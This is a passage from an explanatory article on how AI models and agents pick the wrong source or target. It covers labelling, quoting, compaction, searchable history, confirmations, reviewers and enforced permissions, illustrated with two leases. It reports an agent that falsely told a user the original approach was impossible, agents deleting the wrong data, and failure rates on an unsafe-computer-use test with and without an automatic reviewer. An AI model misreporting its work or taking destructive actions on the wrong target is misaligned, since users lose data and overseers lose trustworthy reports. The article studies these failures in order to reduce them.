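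In the second test, they left the document alone and replaced the stored results for the question and answer with those from another run, which had an identical question and answer but a different document. This time the report changed in 100% of cases, and the model credited the source from the other run. With longer paragraphs from Wikipedia, the report changed in 97.2 to 100% of cases.

These models keep some trace of how they reached an answer and use it when asked, rather than making up a story afterwards, but that doesn't make their reports accurate. Afendulev and colleagues were studying what controls the report, not how often it is right, so they kept only runs in which the original answer and report were the expected ones. They also couldn't tell whether the trace records that the model used the document or only that the document contained the answer. If a document states that the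 capital is Paris, the model credits the document, although it might have given the same answer from memory. Abbas and colleagues found a similar weakness in citations.

A product may also erase the trace by removing an old document to save space and having the model reprocess the rest of the conversation. The new cache will have no trace of that document, even though the question and answer look the same.

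A user with two leases needs the model to make a finer distinction, between one document and another, and the same method could test whether it does. In one run, lease A requires 90 days' notice and lease B requires 30, and in the other run the values are reversed. The experimenter asks for the longer notice period, which is 90 days in both runs, then swaps the stored results for the question and answer between the runs and asks which lease the figure came from. If the model names the lease that had the 90-day clause in the other run, its trace identifies a particular document. If it names the lease that has the clause in the current run, it is probably reading the leases again.

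## What reduces these errors?

Some remedies help a model choose the right source, and others limit the damage when it chooses the wrong one. Clear labels on a set of leases, for example, make a model more likely to read the right one. An undo button lets the user restore a lease that an agent deleted by mistake, but it doesn't affect which lease the agent chooses.

### Labels that match the request

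Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends enclosing each document in tags, giving its source in a separate tag, and putting the request after the documents. With plain headings instead of tags, a prompt about the two leases could look like this:

```
DOCUMENT: Lease for 14 Mill Street (current)
(full text of the lease)
END OF DOCUMENT: Lease for 14 Mill Street

DOCUMENT: Lease for 9 Hill Road (ended March 2026)
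(full text of the lease)
END OF DOCUMENT: Lease for 9 Hill Road

REQUEST: How much notice must the tenant give under the
lease for 14 Mill Street? First quote the notice clause and
name the document it comes from. Then answer. If that
document has no notice clause, tell me so.
```

The request repeats the words of the label, so the model can match "14 Mill Street" instead of relying on the order of the documents. The last sentence gives the model an alternative to using the clause from Hill Road. But the notice clause may still be nine pages away from the nearest label. Repeating the address at the top of every page would bring the two closer. Reuter and colleagues did something similar to help search, putting a document summary in front of each passage.

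Referring to inputs by name probably works better than referring to them by number. *LongBench Pro* (2026), a test of long inputs, required its question writers to identify sources uniquely and to prefer titles and section names over made-up codes. *PDMR* (2026) tested a search system that finds text by its identifier. On one set of questions, the right result came first 48.8% of the time with title-based identifiers and 45.6% with random numbers. This gain is small and comes from a different task, so it's only weak evidence about prompts.

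Anthropic gives no figures for the effect of labels. In a June version of its guide, Anthropic reported that putting the request last could improve responses "by up to 30% in tests", but it did not describe the tests.

A label can help the model only to identify which source the request is about. When Huynh and colleagues named the right image in the prompt, Qwen2.5-VL recovered only a small part of the accuracy it had lost to the extra images.

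### Writing out what "it" means

Software can rewrite a user's question before the model answers it. If the user asks, "Can I end it in June?" and the earlier messages make clear what "it" refers to, the new version might be "Can the tenant end the lease for 14 Mill Street in June?"

*Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) describes how Anthropic ran into this problem while building a test. Claude had written questions about single passages of a government document, such as "What is the publication date of this notice?" When the team combined many passages into one long input, that question no longer had one answer because the input contained a dozen notices. The team then told Claude to describe the notice in full in each question.

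Developers can also rewrite the documents. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (2026) describes replacing pronouns and shorthand in technical documentation with component identifiers and adding each component's role or location, so that a search is less likely to confuse similar parts. The paper doesn't measure how much this helps.

Rewriting has its own risk, because the software may misread what "it" refers to. The answering model then receives a clear request about the wrong lease, with no sign of the mistake. The software should therefore show the user the new wording and leave truly ambiguous requests unchanged. *MemoryDocDataSet* (2026) includes questions that could test this, in which the system has to work out from a conversation which document someone meant and then find the answer in that document. Scoring the two steps separately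 would show which one failed.

### Giving the model less to read

The simplest remedy is to leave out the Hill Road lease. *LLMQuoter* (2025) compared answers based on a full context with answers based only on the relevant quotes. With only the quotes, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 88.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 24.4% to 62.2% for a Llama model with a billion parameters. The researchers supplied the correct quotes, so these gains are what a perfect filter would achieve, but a real filter will sometimes remove the clause the model needs.

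Restricting a search works similarly. *When More Documents Hurt RAG* (2026) looked at a collection of 14,244 passages, mostly from three yearly editions of the same Californian construction specifications. Searching only the relevant section left at most 1,202 passages to search. Results for small sections worsened most when the search covered the whole collection, so small sections should benefit most from the restriction. But the same section may appear in all three editions, so a question about 2024 also needs a filter for the year.

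The equivalent for photos is cropping. Anthropic recommends giving Claude a tool that zooms in on part of an image, and reports consistent improvements but gives no figures. FOCUS adds noise to the other images. It keeps all the images available but needs an extra run for each one.

When the model needs every document, it can read each one in a separate call. Wang and colleagues did this in a system where copies of a model debate their answers. On *AmbigDocs*, it raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 41.2% to 52.7% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 54.2% to 58.2%.

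Two further experiments help explain why. On a test with contradictory documents, accuracy rose by 21.1 points between the first and third rounds of debate without a separate step to combine the answers, so the debate itself matters a lot. Separating the documents seems to help too. The researchers gave one valid answer a single supporting document and the other up to three. With all the documents in one context, accuracy fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, while separate copies mostly avoided the drop.

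Wang and colleagues' own test has about 5.5 documents per question, so three rounds with a combining step can take around 20 model calls instead of one.

Software can handle the lease question without a debate by asking the model for the notice period in one call per lease and adding each lease's name to the answer itself. The model can still misread a clause, but it can't take the 90 days from another lease, because each call includes only one. Separate calls would work less well for a request to compare the leases, just as they hurt when a question required models to compare images.

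### Quoting before answering

Asking a model to quote the relevant passage before it answers puts that text right next to the answer. The user can also check the quote.

In 2023, Anthropic tested prompting methods on multiple-choice questions about inputs of 70,000 and 95,000 tokens. Telling Claude Instant 1.2 to copy out relevant quotes before answering improved its accuracy in every direct comparison but slowed it slightly. The best prompt overall also included worked examples. It raised the larger Claude 2's score from 93.9% to 96.1%, a 36% reduction in errors, though the examples may account for some of the improvement.

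Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, went a step further. Their method works like this:

1. The model copies the relevant evidence from the long input.
2. Software starts a new prompt that contains only that evidence and the question.
3. The model answers from the short prompt.

With 26,250 tokens of essays between a maths problem and the question, the longest length tested, the method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. With no essays, accuracy still rose from 70.6% to 76.2%, so part of the benefit comes from reciting the evidence and not from shortening the input. GPT-4o gained much less on questions about collections of documents. Its accuracy rose by at most 4 points, and it didn't improve at 128,000 tokens on the easier of two question sets.

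The method needs a second call, and it depends on the model copying the right evidence. If the model copies the clause from Hill Road, the new prompt won't contain the Mill Street lease, so the model can't correct itself. Software can easily catch this by searching for the quoted words in the Mill Street lease alone, because the clause there won't contain "90 days".

Training can add to what a prompt achieves. *LongR* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-8B that used the same quoting prompt. One had also been rewarded during training for its use of the context, and it scored 36.2% on a test of long inputs, compared with 31.8% for the other. On the longest inputs, the gap was 9.5 points.

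Longer reasoning also lets a model list the candidates before picking one, with mixed results. It apparently helped Claude Opus 4.6 find the right riddle among eight. But in Wang and Sun's streams of updates, most reasoning models did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts.

### Changing how the model reads

Before the newest models, researchers tried to correct position bias inside the model. Hsieh and colleagues tried calibrating its attention. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made a smaller change, described in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*.

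Yu and colleagues found that some numbers in an activation rise or fall steadily from the start of the text to the end. They chose one and multiplied it by a factor between 0.5 and −1, which weakens or reverses this position signal. They changed it only in the middle layers, and only in the calculation that determines which earlier tokens the last token draws on.

The method's largest average gain was 15.2 points, on looking up an item in a list of 140 pairs. But Llama-2-13B's score on the same task fell from 71.0% to 53.9%, and every model improved little on average across a broader set of 16 tasks. Yu and colleagues also noted that newer models such as Qwen2.5 were already nearly perfect on such lookups, so the method had little room to improve them. By 2026, the position of the right document made little difference to GPT-5.2's accuracy.

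Outdated values are a harder problem. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, March 2026) proposes SleepGate, a system that periodically cleans up the results a model has stored for earlier tokens. It marks an entry as outdated when a later one seems to be about the same thing. A small network then gives each entry a retention score between 0 and 1, and the system can suppress entries, delete them, or merge related ones into a summary.

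Xie tested only suppression, which changes the attention an entry receives:

new weight ∝ old weight × r⁵

An entry with r = 0.01 keeps one ten-billionth of its weight, so it has almost no influence on the answer.

| Values given for one item | With SleepGate | Same small model without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 30.5% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 2.5% |

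The comparison is weak evidence about interference because the ordinary model had hardly learned the task. It got just 8% right even with only one value, when nothing was outdated. The model also had only 793,000 parameters and processed made-up symbols instead of text.

SleepGate's results show that a network can learn to suppress up to nine old values, more than most conversations contain. But at 30 values, 62% of its answers were outdated. Of the two explanations Xie suggests, the one that fits better is that the system could no longer tell so many similar entries apart. The other is that the combined leftover influence of the old entries might outweigh the right one, but 29 entries, each reduced to one ten-billionth of its weight, couldn't do that.

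Suppressing old values could also cause new errors. A tenant may well ask what the notice period was before the landlord changed it.

### What a summary loses

When a long session fills the context, the harness usually replaces the older part with a summary, a step developers call compaction. *KVMem* (2026) gives a short argument for why this can lose the referent. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H. Two different histories can have the same summary:

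C(H₁) = C(H₂)

For example, the user may have asked the agent to delete the Hill Road lease in one history and the Mill Street lease in the other, while both summaries read "User wants the old lease deleted." A model that has only the summary can't tell which history it came from. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that the agent writes the summary before it knows the next question. Each later summary builds on the one before, so a lost detail doesn't come back.

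Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured such losses in 44 real coding sessions. A language model extracted 269 instructions that users had given, and another judged whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries lost 19% of the instructions overall, or 24.5% according to a second judge. They lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent that loses an instruction like "Don't touch the Mill Street lease" may treat both leases as possible targets.

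Summaries can also swap one thing for another. *Slipstream* (2026) gives examples from real runs. In one, the agent had finished editing a file called a.py and was supposed to leave b.py untouched, but the summary included an instruction to remove a function "from everywhere". In another, the summary replaced the right person with an invented one, and the agent then searched for the wrong person. These examples don't show how often swaps happen.

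In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), Claude lost facts but didn't swap them. The researchers compressed 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary of about 3,000 characters and asked Claude about 20 of them. It answered eight correctly and reported that the other 12 were missing. With so few questions, the true rate of wrong answers could still be as high as about 14%. The summary had room for only one and a half characters per fact, so some of the right answers probably came from general patterns or from training.

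A simple precaution is to have the summary copy names exactly. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) uses a summary prompt with a section for identifiers, such as file names and web addresses, which the model must not shorten or reconstruct. This helps only if the summary also records what each identifier is for. An entry such as "Old lease = hill_road_lease.pdf, delete only this file" makes clear which file the request is about, unlike a bare list of both file names.

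### Notes and searchable history

The alternative is to keep the earlier material and let the agent search it. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature in Codex that keeps notes from one context to the next and makes earlier contexts searchable. Astra can find a requirement or test result that is missing from its notes. OpenAI published no comparison with ordinary summaries.

Anthropic similarly suggests that an agent can sometimes start with an empty context and read its progress notes and files. The sample notes in Anthropic's guide include a reminder not to remove tests, the kind of instruction that summaries tend to omit.

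The results of the two experiments on saved history seem to conflict. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it. This was no better than a plain summary on any of three benchmarks, and on one of them it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, had more success. They studied a session in which an agent had found a way to do what the user wanted, but after its first summary it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. The researchers reran the session from just before that summary, 35 times with each of three methods.

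Their own method keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible text word for word, cuts other material, and adds a search tool. The agent stuck to its plan about twice as often with this method as with a summary. It stuck to the plan in all 15 runs where nothing was removed.

The third method also had a search tool but kept much less of the original text, and it did about as badly as the summary. That may explain the disagreement, because a search tool helps only if the agent realises that something is missing, and the user's own words remind it what to look for. But this was only one session, and the researchers had designed the winning method themselves. The test also measured whether the agent kept to a plan, not whether it kept track of the right file.

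Keeping more text leaves less room for new work, but summarising it can create extra work. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), agents whose history was compacted made 1.7 to 3.1 times as many calls. In one group of weaker agents, the share of runs that became long and repetitive rose from 11% to 23%.

### Showing the exact target

An agent can show the user what it is about to delete. The code that identified PocketOS's volume would have meant nothing to most people. A better message would be "Delete the lease for 9 Hill Road, which ended in March 2026? The current lease for 14 Mill Street will stay." It names both leases, so the user can see which one the agent chose and what the alternative was.

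Suppose the user wants the Hill Road lease deleted, but the agent picks Mill Street:

| Safeguard | What happens |
|---|---|
| Confirmation that describes the lease | The user can refuse, if they read the message |
| Permission to delete only the Hill Road file | The deletion fails |
| Permission to delete anything in the lease folder | The agent deletes the Mill Street lease, but other folders are safe |
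| Preview of the changes | The user can reject the deletion before it takes effect |
| Undo | The user can restore the lease after noticing the mistake |

In every row, the agent has already chosen the wrong lease, so these safeguards only stop the action or limit the damage. An action gate that compares the candidate leases can work earlier, by making the agent ask before it chooses one.

Questions may also become less disruptive. OpenAI says that Astra can ask a question in Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, but waits for a reply before consequential decisions. The less of the user's time a question takes, the surer an agent should be before it acts without asking. If a mistake wastes 2 minutes and a question takes 6 seconds of the user's time instead of 30, the confidence the agent needs rises from 75% to 95%.

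A second system can also check the model's actions. On OpenAI's internal test of unsafe computer use, which uses tasks chosen to provoke mistakes, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 22.0% without the company's automatic reviewer and 4.3% with it. For Astra, the reviewer lowered the rate from 2.4% to 1.8%. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the failures involved the wrong target.

### Permissions that software enforces

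Withholding an agent's permission to do something is a stronger safeguard than instructing it to be careful. Anthropic provides instructions for Claude never to send a payment itself, but warns that they don't enforce anything. If an agent should never pay, Anthropic advises giving it a tool that queues payments for a person to release, and no tool that can move money. The agent might still prepare the wrong payment if it confuses two landlords, but it can't send it.

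Narrow permissions reduce these errors only if someone other than the agent sets them. If the agent picks the Mill Street lease by mistake and then requests access to that file alone, the permission still lets it work on the wrong lease. Babu and Indukuri saw a similar problem when they locked agents to an account that was wrong from the start.

Undoing an error is the last resort. Anthropic recommends Git, a program that records versions of files, partly because it lets an agent or user return to an earlier version. This works only for files that Git has recorded, and only after someone notices the error. Git can't recall an email sent to the wrong landlord, so a queue is safer for messages as well.
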